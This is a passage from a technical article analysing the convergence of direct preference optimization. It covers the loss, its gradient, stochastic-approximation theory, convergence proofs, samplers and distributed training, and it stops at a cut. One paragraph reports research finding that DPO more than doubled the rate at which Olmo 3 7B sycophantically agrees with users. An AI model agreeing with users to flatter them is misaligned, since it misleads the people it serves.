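# Convergence and divergence of direct preference optimization

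## What DPO trains and what it means to converge

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO replaces both stages with gradient descent on a single loss over a fixed set of comparisons.

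"Convergence" of DPO training can mean several things, and one can easily occur without the others. The loss can approach its lowest possible value while the model's parameters grow without limit. The loss can also stabilize while the model's performance gets worse. Distinguishing these cases requires understanding the loss, the assumptions behind it, and a little theory about gradient descent on noisy data.

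### Preferences as probabilities

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. The policy π is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The probability π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token (word fragment) of y in turn. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a model that has already been trained to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In a preference pair, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one.

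To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they arise. DPO takes over the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden reward r and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the first is preferred. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 75% when the first answer's reward is higher by log 3 (about 1.1) and to about 98% when it is higher by 4, but no finite difference brings it to 100%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any preference probability.

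### From reward to loss

RLHF and DPO share one objective. Both look for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same answers. It equals zero when the two policies agree and is positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: a learned reward is accurate only near the answers it came from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

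On paper, this problem needs no reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, goes through the solution line by line. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization of the average of

log π(y | x) − log[π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)].

If the expression in square brackets summed to one over all answers, this average would itself be a KL divergence. It doesn't, so one divides by its sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). What remains is a KL divergence between π and the normalized expression, minus log Z(x), which the choice of π cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments coincide. So the best policy is

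π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This target policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write, so nobody can compute it.

Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

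The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. Define the margin m as log(π/π_ref) for the preferred answer minus log(π/π_ref) for the rejected one. For the target policy, the probability that y_w beats y_l is then exactly σ(β·m). Put a trainable policy π_θ with parameters θ in place of the unknown π*, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

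L(θ) = −E[log σ(β·m_θ)].

The average is now over pairs in the dataset. An implementation needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference, and a few lines of code to subtract them.

Rafailov and colleagues show that forcing the reward into the form β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward, does not rule out any preferences. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same target policy, and under mild assumptions every class of equivalent rewards contains one of this form. The result concerns what an unrestricted policy can represent and does not establish whether a given training run on a given dataset reaches the target policy.

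### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). The reference stays fixed, so its terms drop out, and the chain rule gives

∇L(θ) = −β · E[σ(−β·m_θ) · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x))].

A descent step therefore raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the pair's weight, σ(−β·m). At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero, every pair has weight one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. When β·m reaches 4, the pair's weight drops to 0.018. A pair that the model ranks badly wrong, with β·m = −4, has weight 0.98. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

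The weight shrinks but never reaches zero at any finite margin, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly still pushes it in the same direction, but more weakly. The coefficient β also sets how quickly the weight shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.018 at a margin of 4, when the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has changed by a factor of about 55 from its starting value. With β = 0.1, the weight reaches 0.018 only at a margin of 40, when the ratio has changed by a factor of more than 10^17.

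### Current recipes and their values of β

DPO and its online variant are still standard in published recipes for training chat and reasoning models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI uses DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI uses online DPO, in which the current policy writes two answers, a reward model ranks them, and the loss applies to that pair. This step follows SFT in the instruction-following models and reinforcement learning in the reasoning models. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes online DPO as an additional alignment step, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes ordinary DPO on a preference dataset from the Olmo project. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report on two open models from a Swiss public consortium. They used online DPO alone on the 8-billion-parameter model,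 but it led to short, brittle answers on the 70-billion-parameter model, so there they ran a round of ordinary DPO first.

Reported values of β need careful interpretation because the same preferences can produce very different target policies at different β. In the objective above, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. If the reference gives two answers equal probability and people prefer the better one three times in four, the target policy favours the better answer by 3 to 1 at β = 1 and by 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1, at β = 0.1.

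Xu and colleagues used β = 25 for the ordinary DPO stage and β = 0.1 for the online one, but this isn't a 250-fold change in the penalty because the ordinary stage used a length-normalized loss. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer, while the normalized variant divides each answer's log-ratio by its length. For two answers of 500 tokens each, a normalized β of 25 corresponds to 0.05 in the standard loss. The OLMo setting in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses a length-normalized loss, and its β of 5 corresponds to 0.01 for answers of that length. When the two answers differ in length, no single conversion factor exists.

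### Gradient descent with noise

A developer never computes the full average in L(θ). Each step uses a small random batch of pairs, so the computed gradient is correct only on average. Stochastic approximation is the theory of iterations of this kind. As Borkar, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, recount, Robbins and Monro designed the method to find a root of a function that one knows only as an average of random values. The recursion is

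θ_(n+1) = θ_n + η_(n+1) · f(θ_n, ξ_(n+1)),

where η is the step size and ξ the random batch. For DPO, f is minus the gradient of the loss on that batch, and its average over batches is −∇L(θ). Split f into this average plus noise with mean zero. The recursion then becomes Euler's method, which traces a curve by short straight steps, for the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

with a random error at each step. Borkar and colleagues call this equation the mean flow. If the errors average out, the iterates end up following the flow, and one can study a smooth deterministic curve instead of a jagged random path.

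The classical Robbins–Monro conditions on the steps are

Σ η_n = ∞ and Σ η_n² < ∞.

The sum of the step sizes is the length of time for which the iteration follows the flow. If that sum were finite, the iteration would stop after a fixed time, whether or not it had converged. The sum of the squared step sizes controls the noise, because the variances of independent errors add and each error's contribution is proportional to η². If this sum is finite, the combined effect of the remaining errors eventually becomes negligible. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions. With constant steps, the iteration never stops but generally keeps fluctuating around the goal as long as the noise persists. With steps of 1/n², it stops too early. The condition on squares is sufficient but not necessary. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and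 Zhang, 2025) includes it in one of two alternative sets of assumptions. The other set requires that the step size multiplied by the accumulated noise tend to zero.

Borkar and colleagues list two ingredients of a convergence proof besides good step sizes: a stable mean flow, and iterates that remain bounded with probability one. Liu and colleagues stress that boundedness has to be proved first, which is "in general challenging", and that convergence then follows easily. Both teams build on a test of the flow very far from the origin. The test replaces θ by cθ, divides the direction of motion by c, and lets c grow. If the resulting flow carries every point back to zero, then under further regularity conditions the iterates remain bounded.

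This test is poorly suited to DPO. In the simplest policy, each answer has one free score, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient from any pair has length at most β√2, no matter how large the scores are. Dividing by c sends it to zero, so the far-away flow is stationary and the test is inconclusive, even for datasets on which the loss has a finite minimum. A proof must establish boundedness another way. One common method is projection, which moves θ back into a fixed bounded region whenever a step takes it outside. This keeps the iterates bounded, but they may settle on the region's boundary, at a point that reflects the choice of region as much as the preferences.

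Real training runs also differ from the theory more than the shared vocabulary suggests. Xu and colleagues trained their smaller model for 948 steps, one pass over the prompts, with a learning rate that warmed up to 5 × 10^(−6) over the first tenth of the run and then declined linearly. The step sizes in a finite run cannot sum to infinity, and if the loss curve flattens towards the end of such a run, the shrinking steps may be the only reason. Xu and colleagues also used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient by running averages, so the mean flow is no longer plain gradient descent. The description so far also assumes that only θ changes. If the reference changes too, at its own rate, the theory needs a two-timescale version. In online DPO, the distribution of pairs shifts with the policy, so the average direction need not be the gradient of any fixed loss.

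### Four meanings of convergence

With the loss and the iteration in hand, the meanings separate as follows.

- Loss convergence: L(θ_n) approaches its infimum, the largest number that the loss never goes below. The loss need not attain this value anywhere.
- Parameter convergence: θ_n approaches a finite point.
- Policy convergence: π_θ approaches the target policy π*, the one that maximizes true reward minus the KL penalty.
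- Quality convergence: the model's answers, by whatever standard the developer actually cares about, stop changing at a good level.

Two answers and one parameter are enough to pull the first three apart. Let the reference give A and B probability one half each, let θ be the log-odds of A under the policy, and set β = 1. The margin in favour of A is then simply θ. Suppose that people prefer A three times in four. With unlimited data, the loss is

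L(θ) = −(3/4) log σ(θ) − (1/4) log σ(−θ).

The loss has one minimum, at σ(θ) = 3/4, or θ = log 3, where the policy assigns probability 0.75 to A. This is also the target policy, since the reward gap is log 3 and β is 1. Gradient descent with Robbins–Monro steps converges to θ = log 3, so the loss, parameter and policy all converge.

Now let the dataset contain a single comparison, which A happened to win. The loss becomes log(1 + e^(−θ)). Any increase in θ lowers it, its infimum is zero, and no finite θ attains zero. The mean flow is dθ/dt = 1/(1 + e^θ). Starting from θ = 0, its solution satisfies

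θ + e^θ = t + 1.

At time 1,000 the parameter is about 6.9 and the loss is about 0.001. At time 1,000,000 they are about 13.8 and 0.000001. In this simplest case of an optimum at infinity, the loss converges while the parameter grows without bound, at a logarithmic rate. The policy also converges, but its limit gives A probability 1 instead of the target's 0.75.

The Robbins–Monro conditions do not prevent θ from diverging here. There is no noise to average out, and the infinite sum of step sizes makes θ grow without bound. With a finite sum, θ would stay finite, but the step-size schedule would determine its final value rather than the preferences. Changing the penalty coefficient β does not help either, because for any positive β the loss keeps decreasing as θ grows.

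Repeating the comparison between the same two answers would help once B won at least one. With ten comparisons, the chance that A wins them all is under 6%. But preference datasets seldom repeat a comparison. Xu and colleagues, for instance, form one pair per prompt in their online stage, from the answers that a judge model scores highest and lowest. The two-answer example also leaves out the important fact that all prompts in a language model share the same parameters. Training on one pair can therefore counteract training on another, which may limit a margin or change it in unexpected ways.

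Quality convergence is the loosest of the four notions and the only one that users notice. The mathematics above covers it only by assuming that the hidden reward r measures what people want. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a first DPO run that converged but produced a model that scored below the SFT checkpoint on downstream benchmarks, a drop that checking only for convergence would have missed. The same recipe did not cause this drop in a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the two mechanisms that balance load across the sub-networks had settings meant for much higher learning rates. With both switched off, DPO made the answers more helpful and preserved reasoning, so the load balancing, rather than the preference loss, probably caused the drop.

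Whether DPO improves a model also depends on what is measured. *Olmo 3* reports an experiment on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, using pairs that contrast an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. DPO raised the average over a set of benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9. Plain imitation of the preferred answers lowered it to 64.5, so the gain depended on the contrast within the pairs. However, DPO lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, in the released pipeline, the rate at which Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with users more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through the later reinforcement learning.

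In other experiments, DPO worked as intended. Xu and colleagues found that preference training raised their average benchmark score from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' tasks, writing film reviews with positive sentiment, a classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot reward directly against KL divergence. DPO reached a higher reward at every level of divergence than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. For dialogue they had no true reward to measure and relied on GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate there dipped slightly as training went on. They asked whether this was over-optimization, in which further training carries the policy away from the reference while its true quality stalls or falls, but they did not settle the question.

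## The view that DPO is a well-behaved estimation problem

The parameter in the last example diverged to infinity because the dataset held a single comparison. With more data and a simple enough policy, DPO becomes the familiar statistical problem of fitting a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. On this view, the loss has a single minimum, gradient descent converges to it at a geometric rate, and the policy at that minimum is close to the target policy. Several groups have proved versions of this claim.

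### Logistic regression on feature differences

Suppose a fixed function ψ(x, y) turns each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, called features, and the policy is

π_θ(y | x) = exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) / Σ_z exp(θ·ψ(x, z)).

This is a log-linear policy. A table with one free score per answer is the special case in which every answer has a feature of its own. The denominator is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the margin. With v = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l), the quantity inside the DPO loss becomes

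β·m = β·θ·v − β·log[π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

The second term is a known constant for each pair. What remains is logistic regression on feature differences, with a fixed offset per example. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is the average over pairs of

β² · σ′(β·m) · v vᵀ,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which is always positive and never exceeds 1/4. No direction has negative curvature, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. If every direction of travel in parameter space lowers the margin of at least one pair, there is exactly one minimum, at a finite θ. The single-comparison dataset failed this test, because raising θ lowered no margin at all.

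In this setting, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is linear in some features, that the policy's features can express everything the reward's features can, and that the reference policy is log-linear too. The target policy multiplies the reference by exp(r/β), so it is also log-linear, and DPO can represent it exactly. Measured on the reward minus the KL penalty, the policy at the exact minimum of the loss on n pairs falls short of the target by an amount of order d/(βn), which goes to zero as n grows.

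A small β helps the policy achieve higher reward but magnifies this estimation error. Nika and colleagues find that when only the true reward counts, the best β is of order √(d/n), which leaves an error of the same order. The error of RLHF with a separate reward model depends on n in the same way, with the number of reward features in place of d.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Convexity guarantees that descent heads for the right place, but it doesn't guarantee speed. The loss log(1 + e^(−θ)) is convex, and θ crawls along it logarithmically. To get a rate, Nika and colleagues use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires a constant c > 0 such that, for every θ,

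½ · ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ c · (L(θ) − L*),

where L* is the minimum of the loss. In words, the gradient can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum.

The rate follows in two lines. Suppose the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. Then a step of size 1/K lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2K), which by the PL condition is at least (c/K) · (L − L*). Each step therefore removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap:

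L(θ_t) − L* ≤ (1 − c/K)^t · (L(θ_0) − L*).

Optimization theorists call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line.

The single-comparison loss violates the condition. For large θ, its gap is about e^(−θ), while half its squared gradient is about e^(−2θ)/2. The ratio of the second to the first tends to zero, so no positive c satisfies the condition for all θ. Nika and colleagues therefore project θ onto a ball of radius B after each step. With steps of order 1/β², their theorem bounds the squared error by a constant times (1/β) · (1 − β/n)^t. They measure the error only along directions in which the dataset's feature differences vary, so the theorem gives no bound for pairs unlike any in the data.

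One step of the published proof doesn't hold in general. To bound the gradient from below, it replaces the squared length of a sum of per-pair gradients with the sum of their squared lengths, which drops the cross terms. When two annotators disagree about the same pair, their gradients point in opposite directions, and the cross terms can cancel the squared lengths. The bound would imply that the gradient is nonzero even at a minimum inside the ball, where it must be zero.

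A safer argument still gives the linear rate, at least when the feature differences span the whole parameter space. Inside the ball, σ′(β·m) never falls below some s > 0. Let λ and Λ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the average of v vᵀ. The curvature is at least β²sλ and at most β²Λ/4 in every direction, so each step of projected gradient descent multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most 1 − 4sλ/Λ. The explicit β² cancels, so β affects this bound only through s.

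But s can be tiny. It is the slope of the logistic function at the largest value of β·m that the ball allows, and it shrinks exponentially in β times the radius. The constants in Nika and colleagues' proof also grow exponentially in this product. Here β·m is the gap in implicit reward between two answers. If the largest gap is 1, s is about 0.197, close to the ideal 0.25. A gap of 4 gives 0.018, which means about 14 times as many steps as the ideal, and a gap of 10 means about 5,500 times as many.

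The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the radius chosen for the ball. The target's parameters lie at a distance proportional to 1/β from the reference's, so a ball just large enough to contain them keeps the exponent near the true range of rewards. A much larger ball raises the exponent and makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

### A table of answers with exact gradients

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, get much sharper constants by simplifying further. They assume a finite list of n answers, with one free score each and rewards between 0 and 1. Every step uses the exact expected gradient, computed from true preference probabilities instead of individual votes. They study how the choice of pairs to compare affects convergence speed.

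Write r̂(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) for the implicit reward, and track the reward error of each pair of answers:

δ(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] − [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)].

All these errors are zero exactly when the policy equals the target policy. Training starts at the reference policy, where r̂ is zero, so initially no error exceeds 1 in absolute value.

Up to a shift shared by all answers, a gradient step changes r̂(y) in proportion to the sum, over the other answers z, of

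w(y, z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z))],

where w(y, z) is how often the sampler draws that pair. The bracket compares the true preference probability with the one the policy implies. By the mean value theorem it equals s·δ(y, z), where s is now the slope of σ at some point between the two reward gaps.

Under uniform sampling all the weights are equal, and one can choose the step size so that the coefficient in front of each bracket is 4/n. For every z, δ(y, z) − δ(y′, z) = δ(y, y′), so the recursion becomes

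δ_new(y, y′) = (1/n) · Σ_z [(1 − 4s)·δ(y, z) − (1 − 4s′)·δ(y′, z)],

with s and s′ the slopes for the two pairs. If every slope were exactly 1/4, one step would remove the whole error. The slopes vary, and what is left over depends on how much.

In the first step all reward gaps lie between −1 and 1, where the slope s is at least 0.197. So 1 − 4s is at most 0.214, and the two terms together leave an error of at most 0.427. From then on an implicit gap can overshoot a true gap of 1 by at most 0.427. The average slope between 1 and 1.427 is 0.1765, so each later step multiplies the largest error by at most 2 · (1 − 4 · 0.1765) = 0.588. This gives the bound of 0.588^T after T steps.

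This rate does not depend on n or β, but the step size depends on both. For the scores themselves, the step size must grow in proportion to 1/β². An exact step also requires summing over all pairs of answers, which is infeasible when the answers are all the texts a language model could write.

With two answers, a better step size can make convergence faster than linear. There is only one reward gap, so near the solution there is only one slope, and a step size matched to it cancels the linear part of the error. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound using three answers, for which uniform sampling remains linear. Three answers with different rewards generally give two independent directions of error with different curvatures, and one step size can't cancel both. For rewards of 1, 1/3 and 0, the step size above eventually multiplies the error by about 0.17 per step, and the best constant step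 size lowers that factor to about 0.06. Both factors are far better than 0.588, but convergence is still linear.

### Weighting pairs by the inverse slope

Since unequal slopes cause the trouble, the remedy is to draw each pair with weight proportional to 1/σ′(r(y) − r(z)). Write a for the true reward gap of a pair and expand the bracket:

σ(a) − σ(a − δ) = σ′(a)·δ − ½·σ″(ξ)·δ²,

for some ξ between a − δ and a. After the weighting, the linear term is simply δ for every pair, and a suitable step size removes it entirely. Only the quadratic term remains. The second derivative of σ never exceeds 0.0963 in size and σ′(a) is at least 0.196, so the new error is at most half the square of the old one. Starting from an error of at most 1, this gives Shi and colleagues' bound of 0.5^(2^T − 1). Newton's method, which divides by curvature, converges quadratically for much the same reason.

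The weights turn out to be easy to produce by sampling, because

1/σ′(a) = 2 + e^a + e^(−a).

The constant 2 comes from uniformly drawn pairs. The exponentials come from pairs in which one answer is drawn with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r), so that one is deliberately good and the other deliberately bad. Because r is unknown in practice, the usable sampler replaces it with the model's current implicit reward r̂, which weakens the bound slightly to 0.611^(2^T − 1).

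| Steps T | Uniform sampling, 0.588^T | Weights from the true reward, 0.5^(2^T − 1) | Weights from the implicit reward, 0.611^(2^T − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.5 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.125 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.0078 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.000031 | 0.00062 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

After one step, the usable sampler has the worst bound of the three, but by the fifth step its bound has reached a level that the uniform bound takes 29 steps to reach. These are worst-case guarantees, and the three-answer example above shows that uniform sampling can converge much faster than its bound guarantees.

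The weights are nearly uniform. With rewards between 0 and 1, 1/σ′ ranges only from 4 to 5.09, so the sampler favours the most lopsided pair over the most even one by 27%. The same restriction means that people never prefer one answer to another more than 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Real preferences are often much stronger. If the largest reward gap is 4, so that people agree about 98% of the time, the same argument bounds the new error by 5.4 times the square of the old one, which is an improvement only once the error is below about 0.18. The fast rate then applies only to the last stretch of training, and we learn little from it about how a run gets there.

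Two other analyses give similar results. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) studies stochastic gradient descent that draws one pair at a time and uses both possible orderings, each weighted by its true probability. The optimal learning rate is then 1/(β²σ′), so the same correction appears in the step size instead of the sampler. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives a smaller upper bound on the error when sampling favours pairs that have large margins and agree with the current policy. This is consistent with the 1/σ′ correction, which grows with the gap, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that training is faster.

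### The sampler on language models

For language models, Shi and colleagues can't draw answers uniformly, because almost every string of tokens is gibberish. They approximate the sampler by mixing the logits (the scores behind each next-token probability) of the current and reference models. They test this method on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and safety, and on Iterative-Prompt, a set of prompts for repeated rounds of preference training.

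In the final round, the new sampler's win rate on test prompts was higher than ordinary DPO's by 7.4 percentage points on Safe-RLHF and 5.4 points on Iterative-Prompt. Its advantage over on-policy DPO, which draws its pairs from the current model, was only 2.4 and 0.9 points.

So on-policy sampling alone accounts for 5.0 of the 7.4 points and 4.5 of the 5.4. The special weighting adds little, and on Iterative-Prompt its effect is so small that many repeated runs would be needed to trust it. Win rates also don't test the theorem, since a sampler could improve answers by finding more informative pairs, even without quadratic convergence. The results support using the sampler in practice, but they are only weak evidence that the table of answers describes what happens inside a transformer.

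### Finite samples and the comparison graph

A table gives every answer its own score, whereas a language model computes scores from shared representations. The model turns the prompt into a vector, the query embedding, and multiplies it by a vector for each possible output, the output's unembedding. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* (2025) analyses gradient descent on DPO with this kind of parameterization, which allows the logits to depend on one another, and with a finite sample of preferences. It still assumes that the preferences come from a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is linear in the representations, so that the policy can fit them.

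Under these assumptions, gradient descent again converges linearly to the optimum of the loss, and the learned reward differences converge to the true ones. The speed depends on two properties of the data. One is the condition number of the matrix of query embeddings, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. This ratio is large when the prompts' embeddings point in nearly the same directions, and descent is then slow along the directions that few prompts share.

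The other is the shape of the comparison graph, which has a node for each answer and an edge for each pair that someone has compared. The bound depends on the graph's maximum degree, which is the largest number of comparisons involving any one answer, and on its algebraic connectivity, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. The algebraic connectivity is zero when the graph is disconnected. If no chain of comparisons links two answers, training cannot reveal their reward difference in the tabular setting.

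If ten answers are arranged in a chain and each is compared only with its neighbours, the connectivity is about 0.1. Comparing one answer with each of the other nine, in a star, also takes nine comparisons but raises the connectivity to 1. Making all 45 possible comparisons raises it to 10. A higher maximum degree requires smaller steps, so the ratio of connectivity to maximum degree is a better rough guide to speed than connectivity alone. By that ratio, the star is about twice as good as the chain, and the full set is about ten times as good as the star. Someone paying for annotations could use this ratio to decide which comparisons to buy.

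Typical preference datasets have few pairs per prompt to choose from. Xu and colleagues' online stage had one pair per prompt, so each prompt's comparison graph had a single edge. Any information about a prompt's other answers must come from other prompts through the shared representations, and only if the reward is linear in those representations.

### Preference data on many devices

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, extends the theory to preferences that stay on separate devices, as privacy rules may require of hospitals or phones. In the federated version, each of N clients takes M gradient steps on its own pairs, a server averages the resulting parameters, and the cycle repeats for R rounds. When every client takes part, the squared gradient of the overall loss, averaged over rounds, is at most

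2(L(θ_0) − L*)/(ηMR) + 2Kηζ²/N + 8K²η²Mκ².

Here L* is the infimum of the loss, η the step size and K the smoothness constant from before. ζ² is the variance of the gradient noise, and κ² measures how much the clients' gradients differ because their users have different preferences. The first term falls with more rounds. The second is sampling noise, which averaging over clients reduces. The third is client drift, which arises because with many local steps each copy of the model moves toward its own users' optimum before the server averages the copies. With η proportional to 1/√R, all three terms vanish as R grows, and reaching a squared gradient norm of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

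The decentralized version has no server, so each device averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in a network. Jiang proves the same leading rate, 1/√R, plus a term that grows when the network is poorly connected. The federated case also has a lower bound, of order Mκ²/S or ζ/√(SR), where S is the number of clients active per round. The upper bound goes to zero with small enough steps, so Mκ²/S can't be a permanent lower limit. Only ζ/√(SR), which shrinks with R, is compatible with long training at decreasing step sizes.

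Unlike the results above, Jiang's theorems guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. With the log-linear policies of Nika and colleagues, the loss is convex, so any stationary point is a global minimum. But Jiang treats an answer as a sequence of H choices, each from a log-linear policy. Each choice has its own denominator, which depends on the earlier choices. Two answers that differ in an early token have different contexts from then on, so their later denominators don't cancel. The difference between their log-probabilities then includes a difference of convex functions, so the loss need not be convex.

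The same is true of every language model that generates text token by token, even one with frozen features and a single trainable layer. So the logistic-regression picture fails even without training a deep network. Jiang's bounds on smoothness and noise also grow in proportion to H, so the step size the theory allows shrinks as answers get longer.

In small experiments, five agents, each with 120 preference pairs, trained DistilGPT-2, a transformer with about 82 million parameters, for 80 rounds. Gradient norms and losses fell steadily in all the main configurations. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the final optimization gap was about 0.56 with one active client per round, 0.29 with three and 0.10 with five. More local steps also helped, with a gap of about 0.87 for one step, 0.096 for three and 0.039 for six. Drift was evidently too weak to matter at a learning rate of 0.0001.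 Stale copies of the model slowed training considerably. After 80 rounds, the gradient norm was near 0.70 when copies could be two rounds old, against 0.30 with fresh ones. The theorems do not cover transformers, so it is encouraging that the trends carry over. However, these numbers do not measure whether the model's answers improved, only how well the optimization went.

### Which assumptions survive in a large network

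The table lists the assumptions used in the proofs. Besides the four usual ones, it includes the assumption that the features are fixed, because the convexity argument depends on it.

| Assumption | What it provides | In a large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable reward: some policy in the class equals the target policy | The minimum of the loss is the right policy, given enough data | Fails strictly; how badly is hard to measure |
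| Full support: the data compare all relevant answers, directly or through others | A unique minimum and a positive rate | Fails for nearly every prompt |
| Bounded parameters | A lower limit on curvature | True of any finite run, but with no useful bound known in advance |
| Exact gradients | The constants 0.588, 0.5 and 0.611 | Fails at every step |
| Fixed features and one choice per answer | Convexity | Fails, since training changes the features and answers have many tokens |

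The assumption of exact gradients is the least worrying one to violate, because stochastic approximation can handle noise, and Shi and colleagues have separate theorems for noisy gradients.

The proofs assume that the parameters stay within a bound fixed before training, and the resulting rate depends exponentially on that bound. Developers don't usually enforce such a bound by projecting the parameters. A finite run does end at finite parameters, but a bound known only after training gives no guarantee about that training.

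Even when the model satisfies the full-support assumption, the data do not. A softmax gives every string some positive probability under the reference, so the target policy is well defined, but the dataset may contain only two of the astronomically many possible answers to a prompt. Nika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that language models usually have more parameters than there are preference pairs. In that case, their comparison favours RLHF with a separate reward model. With billions of parameters, an error bound of order d/(βn) is correct but too large to be informative.

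Realizability matters most, because without it minimizing the loss can give the wrong policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three answers, unlimited Bradley–Terry preferences and exact minimization of the loss, in which the policy class cannot express the true reward. Although the data cover every answer, DPO can move the policy in the wrong direction, depending on how often each pair appears. If comparisons of the first two answers dominate, the policy moves the right way; other proportions move it the wrong way or may leave it where it started. Under realizability, with unlimited data, the proportions would affect only how fast DPO converges.

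## The view that the loss is at fault

The estimation view assumes that the DPO loss has a minimum for training to approach. It has none when the policy is flexible and each pair has one label, which is how developers usually collect preferences. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) attributes DPO's tendency to overfit to this lack of a minimum. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) attributes to it policies whose probability of producing even the preferred answers falls toward zero. Both papers replace the logistic loss with a squared loss around a finite target.

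### A margin that never stops growing

The earlier example of a single comparison, which A won against B under a reference that gave each answer probability one half, had β = 1. For general β the loss is log(1 + e^(−βm)), and gradient descent with very small steps follows

dm/dt = β / (1 + e^(βm)).

Multiplying both sides by β(1 + e^(βm)) and integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

βm + e^(βm) = 1 + β²t.

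For large t the exponential dominates, and m ≈ (1/β) · log(β²t), so the margin grows without limit, like (1/β) log t.

At t = 10 the margin is about 2.2 for β = 1 and 0.5 for β = 0.1. The two margins are almost equal near t = 100, and at t = 1,000,000 they are about 13.8 for β = 1 and 92 for β = 0.1. With a small β, the margin grows more slowly at first because the gradient is proportional to β, but the gradient also takes longer to fade.

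### When a finite optimum exists

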